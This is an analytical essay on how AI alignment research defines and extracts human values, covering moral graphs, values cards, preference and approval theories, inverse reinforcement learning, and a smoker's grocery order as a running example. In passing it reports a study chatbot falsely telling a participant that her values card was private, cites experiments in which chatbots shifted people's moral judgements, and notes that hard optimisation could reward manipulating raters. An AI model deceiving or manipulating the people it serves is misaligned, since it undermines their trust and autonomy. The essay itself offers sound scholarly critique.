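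Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards carry over to new situations. Participants picked the cards they judged wise to apply in their scenario, choosing cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3%. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. But the software had first selected the cards most similar to the participant's own, so participants may never have seen unsuitable ones. And if a card from the abortion interviews suits a question about rioters' weapons equally well, it may be agreeable enough to suit any question, which would count against the researchers' claim that the cards give fine-grained guidance.

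In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these interviews. As more people took part, it rose towards the top of the PageRank results, although nobody had identified these participants to the software as experts. Its rank by direct votes fell slightly. However, these women expressed 20 different values, and the detailed comparison follows only one.

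### Influence and optimisation

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may bias the results, since it writes the stories that people judge. It also writes the cards. Other experiments give some reason to worry. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced participants even when it came without an argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot was instructed to make people's strict judgements of immoral acts more lenient and their lenient ones stricter. The 53 participants also talked to a neutral chatbot for comparison, and 47 provided follow-up data.

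The interviewer in the moral graph study had no such instructions, so these experiments show that a chatbot can change people's values, but not that this one did. A fairly easy check would be to repeat the interviews with a different model, or to write equally persuasive stories for both directions of each arrow. If readers agree both that the astronomy enthusiast became wiser and that someone else became wiser by giving up his enthusiasms for a steady routine, their answers mostly reflect how persuasive the writing is.

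Klingefjord and colleagues also hope that moral graphs will be safer to optimise. Each value applies only in certain contexts, so a system is less likely to push it to an extreme, and they think the cards are closer than preferences to what people care about. A reader of *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, the LessWrong post that announced the work, objected that training a system hard to produce text that people rate highly on some card would still reward it for manipulating the raters. The reader thought the protection came from using a language model that has learned from ordinary human text and asking it to follow the card mildly. That seems right, since a strong optimiser could exploit even one error in the description.

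### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) treats values cards as one example of a wider class. Its other authors include Zhi-Xuan, whose criticism of preferentism it extends from single AI systems to companies, markets and governments. For example, a platform's software reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to an engagement figure, which the company then counts as a daily active user and investors see as part of quarterly revenue. As a remedy, the paper proposes a *thick model of value*, which restricts what may count as a value and keeps a record of reasons and social meaning. The name comes from "thick concepts" in philosophy, such as cruelty, which describe and evaluate at once, and from "thick description" in anthropology.

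The paper objects to bare preferences mainly because they mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Discarding choices made under pressure or addiction requires a normative assumption that the preferences don't contain. Preferences also leave out people's reasons, which hides moral arguments. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste. The change from accepting slavery to rejecting it likewise looks like a change in fashion. Finally, preferences reduce social practices to private gains. A person may bow in greeting without getting any reward from it, simply because that is how people show respect where she lives.

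*Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises the written principles that many developers now use instead of preferences. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help him pass by giving them, help him learn by refusing, or explain the concepts and let him work out the answers. The instruction doesn't specify which, so the model has to rely on patterns in its training data. If it then does harm and the developer adds "but be safe", nobody can predict how the two instructions will interact. Free text also doesn't restrict what can be recorded as a value, so it can include slogans, or ideas that the chatbot suggested and the user merely went along with.

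Some of these objections also apply to values cards. A card is text, and a model attending to "signs of genuine curiosity in the user" must interpret that phrase just as it must interpret "helpful". The card is a real improvement because it gives the model more information. But the paper also compares thick models to a type system in programming, which checks mechanically that each piece of a program has the right form. In the moral graph study, GPT-4 instead decided whether an item was constitutive or instrumental, and the participant could accept that decision too.

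The paper sets three requirements for a better model. It should separate values from passing tastes, addictions and the effects of manipulation. It should represent values and norms that people hold collectively, such as trust within a community. And it should record enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in unforeseen situations. The paper then describes four ways to restrict what counts as a value or norm.

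| Restriction | What a candidate must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or format | Concern living well, or fit a set form | Acquiring wealth fails if it is only a means |
| Link to practice | Come from real moral situations, or from rules that a community accepts | A trend isn't a norm, however many people follow it |
| Fitness | Serve the purpose for which people have values or norms | Honesty tends to be useful from many standpoints |
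| Improvement | Correct an earlier value, or reconcile two | Respect can show when tact matters more than honesty |

Moral graph elicitation uses the format restriction for its cards and the improvement test for its arrows. The other two would exclude different things. For example, a hermit's private ideal might meet the format restriction but fail a test of whether a community accepts it.

### Implementations so far

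Klingefjord and colleagues tried out their cards by having GPT-4 look up suitable ones during a conversation with one of the researchers, who played the parent of a boy who hates taking Ritalin. They didn't train a model, but in 2024 they wrote that they were fine-tuning one on a larger graph and would soon know whether people liked it better. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a $5,550 grant towards this work, to pay for synthetic data. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, marks the larger graph and the model as funded and in progress.

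Later projects apply the idea to institutions. In June 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute announced an experiment with "market intermediaries", which would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much the consumers' lives had improved. Edelman and the podcast host Jim Rutt have also discussed a "super negotiator" for contracts. *Full-Stack Alignment* also counts some work by other groups, such as simulated agents that infer a community's norms from behaviour that individual desires don't explain. But it describes the field as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It lists as an open question whether attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse. The 2023 participants judged a process rather than a chatbot, and the Institute expected their satisfaction to drop once a moral graph had consequences that some of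 them disliked.

### Is the format neutral?

*Full-Stack Alignment* claims that a thick model can restrict the form of values without dictating their content, much as a grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what they say with them. The abortion case tests this claim well because participants started with strong convictions and ended with cards that hardly anyone would object to.

Some of those convictions changed in the process. Suppose a participant says that the girl should talk to her local religious leader. The Meaning Alignment Institute treats this as a rule and suggests that the reason behind it may be that she needs wise mentors. But she is free to ignore a mentor's advice, while for some believers a religious leader has authority, and obeying him is part of living well. Schwartz's theory would count such obedience as a value, under tradition or conformity. The chatbot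 asks what good thing a rule enables. This question assumes that the rule serves something else, but a person who obeys God because he is God may have no other reason to give.

The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card lost more than this. She objected to abortion because she thought it killed a baby, but her card doesn't mention the baby. She also said that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot falsely assured her that the card was only for ChatGPT's conversations with her. In fact, the project aimed at one model for everybody, and her card went into the shared graph. When she limited her approval to fellow Christians, the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. Under the winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with her faith and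 her conscience. This replaces the participant's appeal to God's commandment with an appeal to personal conscience, though it may well be the best way for a chatbot to treat a frightened girl.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply that people adopt ideological statements, which they define as statements that aim to justify one social order over another, for many reasons. Someone may oppose hierarchies because she wants to hear from the powerless, because she thinks large hierarchies are inefficient, or because her friends oppose them. The interview is supposed to keep her values and set aside her other reasons. They say most apparent conflicts between values then turn out to be conflicts between slogans, or between values that suit different contexts. They also found no correlation between how ideological a participant's first answer was and how well she felt the result expressed what she cared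 about.

This is decent evidence that the interview doesn't simply convert people against their will. But the survey covered only whether the values people submitted and voted for expressed what they care about, not whether anything was missing. A card about faith can express something that matters to the woman and still omit the claim that mattered most to her. The Institute concedes that some rules have no value beneath them, and says that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person, which for the woman's purposes doesn't translate the rule.

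The definition of ideology also covers some of the best moral convictions people have had. The goal of "Abolish slavery", for example, is to replace one social order with another. An interviewer could find respect for human dignity behind it, but plenty of slaveholders would have said they respected human dignity too. If both sides accept the same card, the software records their agreement but not their disagreement about whether to free anyone.

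Excluding instrumental aims raises a similar difficulty. Most people want money for what it buys, so it makes sense to ask them what that is. But Schwartz's list includes power, which includes control over resources, and some people seem to want wealth for its own sake. If the interviewer believes them, the filter accepts anything a person sincerely calls part of living well. If the interviewer keeps asking until they name something nobler, it is applying a view about which lives are good.

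The paper's format is probably easiest to defend by comparison with preferences and free text, which are also presented as neutral but in practice favour whoever can shape people's choices or popularise a slogan. A format that anyone can inspect is easier to challenge. The interviewer, rather than the definition, was also responsible for much of what the interview removed. Whether an act kills someone is a criterion that people use in choosing, and it isn't merely instrumental, so the woman's card could have listed it. Her card would then have conflicted directly with "Informed Autonomy", and there might have been no third value that both sides found wiser. For such conflicts, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models for different groups, or a vote.

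## Comparing the theories, and why they are hard to separate from their methods

Klingefjord and colleagues designed their interview and their definition of values together, so when a values card leaves out what mattered most to someone, it is hard to tell whether the interview or the definition caused the omission. Most of the other theories have the same problem. The last column of the table shows whether each theory's extraction method could give a wrong answer by the theory's own standard.

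| Theory | Source | Assumption kept | Assumption changed | Extraction method | Could the method be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | Psychology | People rank broad goals | AI researchers apply the ranking to machines | Questionnaire | Yes: people can misjudge their priorities |
| Choice | Economics | Choices reveal a ranking | The ranking becomes a target | Purchases or comparisons | Only through noise or missing data |
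| Christiano's approval | Decision theory | Take the action with the highest expected score | The score is an overseer's rating | Prediction of the rating | The prediction could, the considered rating couldn't |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Philosophy | A better-informed self has authority | One person's good becomes a plan for humanity | Simulated reflection | A poor simulation could, a perfect one arguably couldn't |
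| Inverse reinforcement learning | Economics, machine learning | Behaviour serves a goal | The person may be irrational | Search for a goal that explains behaviour | Yes, but behaviour alone can't expose the error |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Economics, machine learning | A utility function can combine preferences | Preferences come from mental models | Short hypothetical questions | Partly: it could misread a model, but the weights are a choice |
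| Sotala's learned concepts | Reinforcement learning, emotion research, moral psychology | The brain learns to predict reward | The stored predictions are the person's values | Map of concepts and feelings | Yes: it could misread a feeling |
| Dearnaley's evolved preferences | Evolutionary psychology | People inherit preferences | A field of research supplies the definition | Further research by AI | Yes |
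| Shard theory | Reinforcement learning, neuroscience | Reward strengthens what led to it | Values are the resulting influences | None yet | Not applicable |
| Wentworth's latent variables | Statistics, decision theory | People maximise expected utility | Utility depends on things they can't observe | Translation between world models | Yes: it could pick out the wrong thing |
| De Font-Reaulx's network | Cognitive science, philosophy | Beliefs and desires explain actions | Values also explain other values | Causal network of beliefs and ends | Yes |
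| Klingefjord and colleagues' attentional policies | Philosophy | Values are criteria for living well | A short list records them | Chatbot interview | Yes: a card could list things the person ignores |

### What alignment researchers changed

The most common change is to use a descriptive theory as a target for an AI system. An economist might fit a utility function to tobacco sales to predict how many packets people will buy if the tax goes up. The forecast may be accurate even if addiction drives most of the sales. But an AI system that takes the same function as its goal will try to keep people supplied with cigarettes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the assumption that preferences represent human values from the assumption that AI systems should be aligned with preferences. An economist can rely on the first for her forecast without accepting the second. Psychologists' theories also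 need an extra argument before anyone uses them as targets. Railton's and Taylor's theories need less of one, since both philosophers already wrote about what is good or worth wanting.

Alignment researchers also apply theories far outside the conditions they were developed for. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Sezener's complaint that most inverse reinforcement learning methods of his day assumed an unchanging environment that the person could see completely, near-optimal behaviour, and a fixed reward function. Sezener thought this reasonable for a task such as grasping an object but unrealistic for high-level human values. A superintelligent system would make the assumptions even less realistic, because it could create situations that no human has been in.

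AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) uses the example of mass to explain what such stretching involves. Before Einstein, physicists had one concept of mass. In special relativity, they can distinguish an object's rest mass $m_0$ from a quantity that grows with its speed $v$:

$$m=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For a car on a motorway, the two differ by about five parts in a quadrillion. At four-fifths of the speed of light, $m$ is two-thirds larger than $m_0$. No measurement on a road could have settled which of them the old word "mass" referred to, because nobody had needed to choose.

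"What she wants" may be a similar phrase. It can refer to what a woman chooses, enjoys or endorses, and these agree often enough that people rarely say which they mean. A system that could change her tastes, or offer her kinds of life that nobody has led, might make the three differ completely.

A less obvious change is that programs now do some or all of the reflection that philosophers left to people. In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, people revise their own judgements and notice when a principle no longer seems right. Yudkowsky has a program simulate people's reflection. In the moral graph study, GPT-4 writes the summary and the person checks it. Delegating reflection is often necessary, since nobody has time to reflect on every decision an assistant makes. But it removes a check that the philosophers could take for granted, which is that a person who reflects for herself at least knows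 what she has concluded.

### A smoker's weekly order

What people choose, enjoy and endorse can also differ in everyday life. Marek smokes twenty cigarettes a day. He buys and enjoys them, but he wishes he could stop, and he would vote for a ban on selling them. A household assistant places his weekly grocery order, which has always included seven packets, and it has to decide what to order this week.

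If his purchases show his values, the assistant should order the seven packets. It can also consider his vote, because a single ranking explains both his purchases and his vote.

| Situation | Utility to Marek |
|---|---|
| No shop sells cigarettes | 3 |
| Shops sell them and he smokes | 2 |
| Shops sell them and he goes without | 1 |

An assistant that maximised this function would buy Marek his cigarettes and support the ban. In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed the idea further with a theory of temptation in which people have preferences over sets of options as well as over the options themselves. An assistant that used this theory might offer to block tobacco from Marek's account for a month. If he accepted, that would be a choice too, so even under a strict choice theory, the assistant's advice would depend on which of his choices it saw.

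A chatbot trained on raters' comparisons would do what the raters expect of a good assistant, probably placing the order and mentioning a service that helps people stop smoking. In Christiano's design, the assistant would predict how highly Marek himself would rate each option after thinking about it. He might rate five packets and some nicotine patches highest. But Christiano suggests a few hours of thought at a desk, and Marek normally lights a cigarette about every 48 minutes, so his rating could depend on whether he is allowed to smoke while he thinks.

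Extrapolation gives a clearer answer. Marek already hopes to become a non-smoker, so a program could conclude that he wants help to stop without simulating a very distant version of him. It gives much less guidance on the ban, because Yudkowsky's AI acts only where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree, and many contented smokers might still object. Dearnaley would probably also favour helping Marek, since he consults people's better-informed wishes when an evolved taste has become harmful. Wentworth and Lorell would reach the same answer if they counted the pleasure of nicotine as a fault in the reward signal, as they do the rush from other drugs.

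Sotala gives less weight to things that people want without liking, but Marek likes his cigarettes. Smoking feels good to him but being a smoker feels bad, and Sotala has no rule for weighing these feelings against each other. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots, whose work Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, distinguish wanting, liking and approving, which makes eight combinations. Marek wants and likes cigarettes but doesn't approve of them. The three researchers propose measuring wanting by what people choose, liking by facial expressions, body language or questionnaires, and approving by what people say they prefer. An assistant could measure all three accurately for Marek and still not know what to order.

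Other methods combine the evidence, but the answer depends on how each method is set up. An inverse reinforcement learner that allows only for random mistakes will infer that Marek wants to smoke. If it also allows for people overvaluing immediate pleasure, it may infer that he wants to stop. Armstrong's synthesis would give the pleasure of smoking less weight because Marek wishes to stop, and might order three packets, a compromise he never asked for. De Font-Reaulx's network would start from ends such as health and calm. If Marek believes that smoking does those ends more harm than good, the network predicts that he won't buy cigarettes. To predict his actual purchases, it has to give smoking a large value of its own, and then it recommends ordering the packets.

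Marek's Schwartz profile might rank security, which covers health, above hedonism, but it contains no score for cigarettes. Shard theorists would expect him to order more cigarettes when he is outside a pub than after his daughter complains about his cough. They don't say which of these orders the assistant should follow.

The moral graph interviewer would ask what Marek pays attention to. He might mention climbing the stairs with his daughter without stopping for breath, and a colleague he talks to only on cigarette breaks. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes an assistant that works out that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. With a card like Marek's, the assistant could look for a way for him to keep the conversations without the cigarettes, which is more helpful than a verdict on seven packets. But the interviewer might treat his support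 for a ban as a slogan and leave it off the card, even though he meant it literally.

Most of the arguments for helping Marek stop rely on what he says he wants. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Scott Alexander's view that stated preferences are often social signalling, and Robin Hanson's view that people profess values mainly to look good. Marek may say he wants to stop because non-smokers like to hear it. That explanation is less likely if he would vote for the ban in a secret ballot.

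The assistant can ask him, and if he replies "five packets, and don't let me change it", it knows what to order. But it still doesn't know what he values, since he might have answered differently an hour later. Knowing all the ordinary facts about him wouldn't settle the question, because the theories differ on which of those facts count.

### When a rating defines what is good

Turchin and Denkenberger claim that one often can't distinguish a theory of human values from the way its author expects a future AI to extract them. They think that values, the learning procedure and the form in which an AI receives its goal all depend on one another. Approval-directed AI is their example, and a good one. But a theory and a method can also depend on each other without being identical, so the claim covers several different problems.

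In Christiano's proposal, the overseer's considered rating is correct by definition. The AI can still make mistakes, because it has to predict that rating. The proposal therefore contains an ideal procedure, which determines the right answer, and a practical one, which estimates it. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the task as defining the behaviour we want from an AI, and explicitly accepts ideal procedures, including ones that assume infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human. A procedure that nobody can run could still define Marek's values, even though it couldn't be used to extract them.

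Yudkowsky's proposal has much the same structure. If a program simulates people badly, its answer is wrong, but the answer from a perfect simulation would seem to be right by definition. Yet Yudkowsky wanted a Last Judge who could reject the result, and Armstrong wanted a final check on his utility function, partly because programmers make mistakes. But Armstrong also worried that a correctly computed result might be terrible, which makes sense only if the procedure doesn't fully define what is good.

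A disagreement between Hibbard and Sezener shows how to tell whether someone thinks a procedure defines values. Hibbard suggested that an AI could ask a simulated person to rate a policy from 0 to 1. Sezener objected that what simulated people say they value may differ from what they value. This objection makes no sense if the ratings define values, so anyone who accepts it must think values are something else, as Schwartz, Sotala, Wentworth and the shard theorists do. In their theories, a questionnaire could put Marek's priorities in the wrong order even if he answered every question sincerely.

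Klingefjord and colleagues' theory is harder to classify. It defines values by what a person attends to when making choices, so a card is wrong if it lists things she never notices, whatever she says in the interview. But their study counted a card as right if the participant approved of it when asked, and didn't observe what participants attended to when they made choices.

### When the data fit too many values

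Inverse reinforcement learning has a different problem. Its theory, that a person's values are their reward function, is separate from the algorithm used to infer that function. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that the designer has to build a normative assumption into the method. That assumption largely determines which values the method infers, and someone who reads only the definition of values will miss it.

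Turchin and Denkenberger think the difficulty goes beyond separating goals from planning, because people "rather arbitrarily" call some mental processes values, which a helper should preserve, and others biases or knowledge, which a helper may change. Jan Kulveit's model of the mind makes this division look even harder. In it, many subsystems each track something, such as hunger or social status, predict a desirable state for it, and signal an error when reality differs. The prediction is partly a belief and partly a motive, and Kulveit thinks it is hardly possible to separate them. If he is right, even a perfect brain scan might not show whether Marek's craving is a value or a mistake.

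Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes Armstrong's agenda, in which the AI does most of the inferring but people have to supply the assumptions, the definitions, the learning method and the way of combining preferences. Two teams could accept Armstrong's definition of a partial preference but choose different weights, and so build assistants that order different numbers of packets for Marek.

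De Font-Reaulx faces a version of this problem when he separates beliefs from desires, and Sotala faces another when he favours liking over wanting. Some welfare economists face it too. As *Full-Stack Alignment* notes, they exclude choices that people make under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, and they have to decide which conditions those are. For Marek, the exclusion would remove about 7,300 cigarettes a year from the evidence and leave the assistant with a few remarks and a hypothetical vote.

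Approval-directed agents avoid the problem of deciding which influences to trust, because they use whatever rating Marek's judgement and craving produce together. A strict choice theory avoids it in the same way. As a result, neither can correct for bad influences. Schwartz mostly avoids the problem by asking people directly how important their goals are, but he still has to decide whether to centre the scores, which is a small assumption of the same kind.

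### When somebody has to choose the questions

*Full-Stack Alignment* argues in a note that even collecting preferences requires a theory of value. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so a researcher has to choose a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, she might ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, or about keeping a promise under pressure. She can recognise these as good questions only if she already has an idea of what integrity is.

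The numbers become unmanageable long before infinity. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe a life, such as whether the person smokes and whether she has children. There are then $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible lives, and the number of pairs to compare is

$$\frac{2^{20}\,(2^{20}-1)}{2}\approx 550\text{ billion}$$

At four seconds per comparison, one person would need about 70,000 years.

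But a much weaker theory can shorten the task. If each fact adds a fixed amount to the value of a life, regardless of the others, then twenty numbers determine all 550 billion comparisons, and a researcher could estimate those numbers from a few hundred well-chosen questions. She has to assume something about how values are structured, but she doesn't need to know what integrity is. Her assumption is probably wrong, since having children may matter more to someone who is healthy enough to play with them. She could discover this by asking some of the questions she skipped because of the assumption.

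The note is right that a researcher can't choose questions without any theory, but her results need not repeat that theory. For example, the researchers who looked for an eleventh value to add to Schwartz's ten could have found one. An initial theory does the most harm when nobody asks questions that could show it to be wrong.

Questions can also favour one part of a person. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Kulveit's warning that carefully designed queries can "give voice to different sub-agent systems" in the mind. Marek will give different answers to "Would you like a cigarette?" and "Would you like to be a smoker?" This problem can affect Christiano's comparisons, Armstrong's short hypotheticals, Schwartz's portraits and the moral graph interview. It can also affect an approval-directed agent, because its designers have to decide which description of an action the overseer would judge.

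An inverse reinforcement learner that only watches people avoids loaded questions, but its designers still choose what it watches and which concepts it can use. John Maxwell, another researcher in Turchin and Denkenberger's survey, points out that an AI can't represent our values unless its concepts can express them. If the assistant records purchases in one category called "tobacco and snacks", it will never learn that Marek wants to give up only one of these. Sotala's map of feelings and Wentworth's translation between world models also need a prior choice of concepts, though neither has to begin with questions. Shard theory doesn't face this problem yet, because it offers no method for extracting values.

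### Learning values or defining them

If designers have to supply so many assumptions, it may be misleading to say that an AI *learns* human values. Armstrong develops this idea in *Learning values, or defining them?* by asking whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. In that match, the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand, and Argentina went through.

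Nobody has searched thoroughly for the teapot, but it is either there or not. By contrast, we already know everything relevant about the match. Whether Argentina really won depends on whether "won" means winning officially or winning within the rules, and further investigation will not settle that.

Armstrong thinks that researchers often treat values like the teapot when they should treat them like the match. They write that people have a true reward function $R$ and that their procedure $P$ estimates it, but most have described only $P$. If $P$ gives a strange answer, someone who believes in $R$ will try to make $P$ converge better on $R$. Armstrong would first ask whether $P$ is a good definition of human values. He recommends this even to people who believe in a true $R$, because nobody has defined $R$ satisfactorily, and it is hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined.

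A reader joked that a teapot on the International Space Station might count, depending on which side of the Earth the station is on. The teapot question does need a definition of "between", but once we have one, there is still a fact to find out, whereas a definition completely settles the question about the football match.

People's values seem to be somewhere between these two cases. Suppose we agree that Marek values whatever he would still want a year after his last cigarette. That gives us a definition, but we don't know what he would want, and a prediction could be badly wrong. So Armstrong is right that someone has to defend the definition, but the match makes the remaining work look too easy, because we don't know everything relevant about Marek.

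Vanessa Kosoy, who wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, is much more confident that there is something to discover. In 2018, she argued that values are a natural concept because intelligence is one. An intelligent agent is good at reaching its goals, so a theory of intelligence needs an account of goals. She expected values to be as well defined as the sun's centre of mass. Astronomers can't say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but the uncertainty is too small to matter for most purposes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) largely keeps that philosophy and argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that one can infer a utility function from behaviour.

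Kosoy's proposal is to look for goals that a person is surprisingly good at achieving. In a simplified form, the score of a utility function $U$ as an explanation of someone's behaviour is

$$\text{score}(U)=\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U)$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies that satisfy $U$ at least as well as the person does. The first term is large if only complicated behaviour does as well as hers. The second penalises contrived goals.

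Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe everything Marek does. A utility function that rewards exactly this behaviour also takes about 1,000 bits, so its score is about zero. If "get nicotine without much trouble" takes 100 bits, and the shortest program that does this as reliably as Marek takes 400, that goal scores 400 − 100 = 300. "Avoid nicotine" scores very low, because a very short program, "stay on the sofa", avoids nicotine better than Marek does.

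The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that the measure can exclude both the trivial explanation and the anti-rational one. It does this by assuming that people value what they are good at pursuing. That normative assumption is sensible in many cases, but it is a bad one for Marek, who is very good at getting cigarettes but very bad at quitting.

In reply to cases like Marek's, Kosoy thinks that behaviour is irrational if people change it once they learn about it, unless the change isn't worth the effort. She attributes irrationality to limited information or computing power, to errors that would vanish in an ideal case, or to influences outside a person's reasoning. Marek has known about the harm for years and still smokes. On her test, either he prefers smoking because stopping isn't worth the effort to him, or nicotine is an outside influence. The second explanation seems more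 plausible, but his behaviour doesn't show that it is correct. Kosoy does allow a policy to include inner processes as well as visible behaviour, which might help if anyone knew which processes to include.

The mathematics is also unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that if two utility functions make the same behaviour ideal, they must be equivalent in a certain technical sense. A later note on the page marks this conjecture as false as stated, though other versions may be true. The conjecture also concerns ideal agents. For less capable ones, Kosoy warns that errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing those goals better.

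She also argues, without relying on this mathematics, that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" is a value judgement, so anyone who discusses alignment already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values. This is a good reply to someone who denies that people have values at all, but Armstrong can accept it and still hold that the definition of those values is partly up to us. Kosoy also expects the remaining ambiguities to have little moral significance, just as the sun's fuzzy edge has little effect on a planet's orbit. But in Marek's case, his health depends on how they are resolved, because that determines whether an assistant helps him smoke or quit.

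### Thermometers and personality tests

Like alignment researchers, early physicists needed a theory before they could trust a measurement. Suppose a physicist in 1800 wanted to check that mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer. She had to know the temperature, and her best instrument for measuring it was a mercury thermometer. Thermometers using other liquids couldn't settle the question, because they disagreed with the mercury one. An alcohol thermometer that matches a mercury thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water reads only about 44°C when the mercury one reads 50°C.

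In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists escaped this circle. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault checked which thermometers agreed with others of their own kind, instead of asking which substance was correct. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Air thermometers followed his scale closely, and physicists could now correct them where they didn't.

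Some scientists drew a conclusion like that of the behaviourists in Turchin and Denkenberger's survey. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring had defined intelligence as what the tests test. If they were right, temperature measured with a mercury thermometer and temperature measured with an air thermometer would be two different concepts, and Regnault could not have found one thermometer better than the other.

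Psychologists later developed the idea of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that no single comparison can establish this. Psychologists have to predict how the trait relates to other things and check many of those predictions, and when one fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a practical requirement that measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.

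Researchers could apply this to values now. Suppose they use interviews and, separately, purchase records to score how much each of 500 people values health and friendship. If the health scores from the two methods correlate at 0.6, while the interview's health and friendship scores correlate at only 0.1, the methods are probably detecting something real about health. If the two correlations are reversed, the interview may mostly measure how much people like to please an interviewer.

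So methods depend on theories in other fields too, and the history of temperature shows that researchers can make progress anyway, though they may have to divide a concept along the way. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs heat without warming, and distinguished heat from temperature. Tests of validity might likewise show that wanting, liking and approving are three stable quantities, and that much of the dispute about Marek comes from calling all of them "values".

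But a physicist who has separated heat from temperature doesn't have to decide which to serve, whereas Marek's assistant has to make that kind of choice, and agreement between instruments won't settle it. Unlike temperature, people also have views about how others should measure them. *New year, new research agenda post* proposes a way of modelling humans that includes their preferences about how they are modelled. On Sunday, Marek might tell the assistant to go by what he says on Sundays and ignore what he orders on Friday nights, and on Friday night he may ask for the opposite. Each request is both evidence about his values and an instruction about how to interpret the other evidence.
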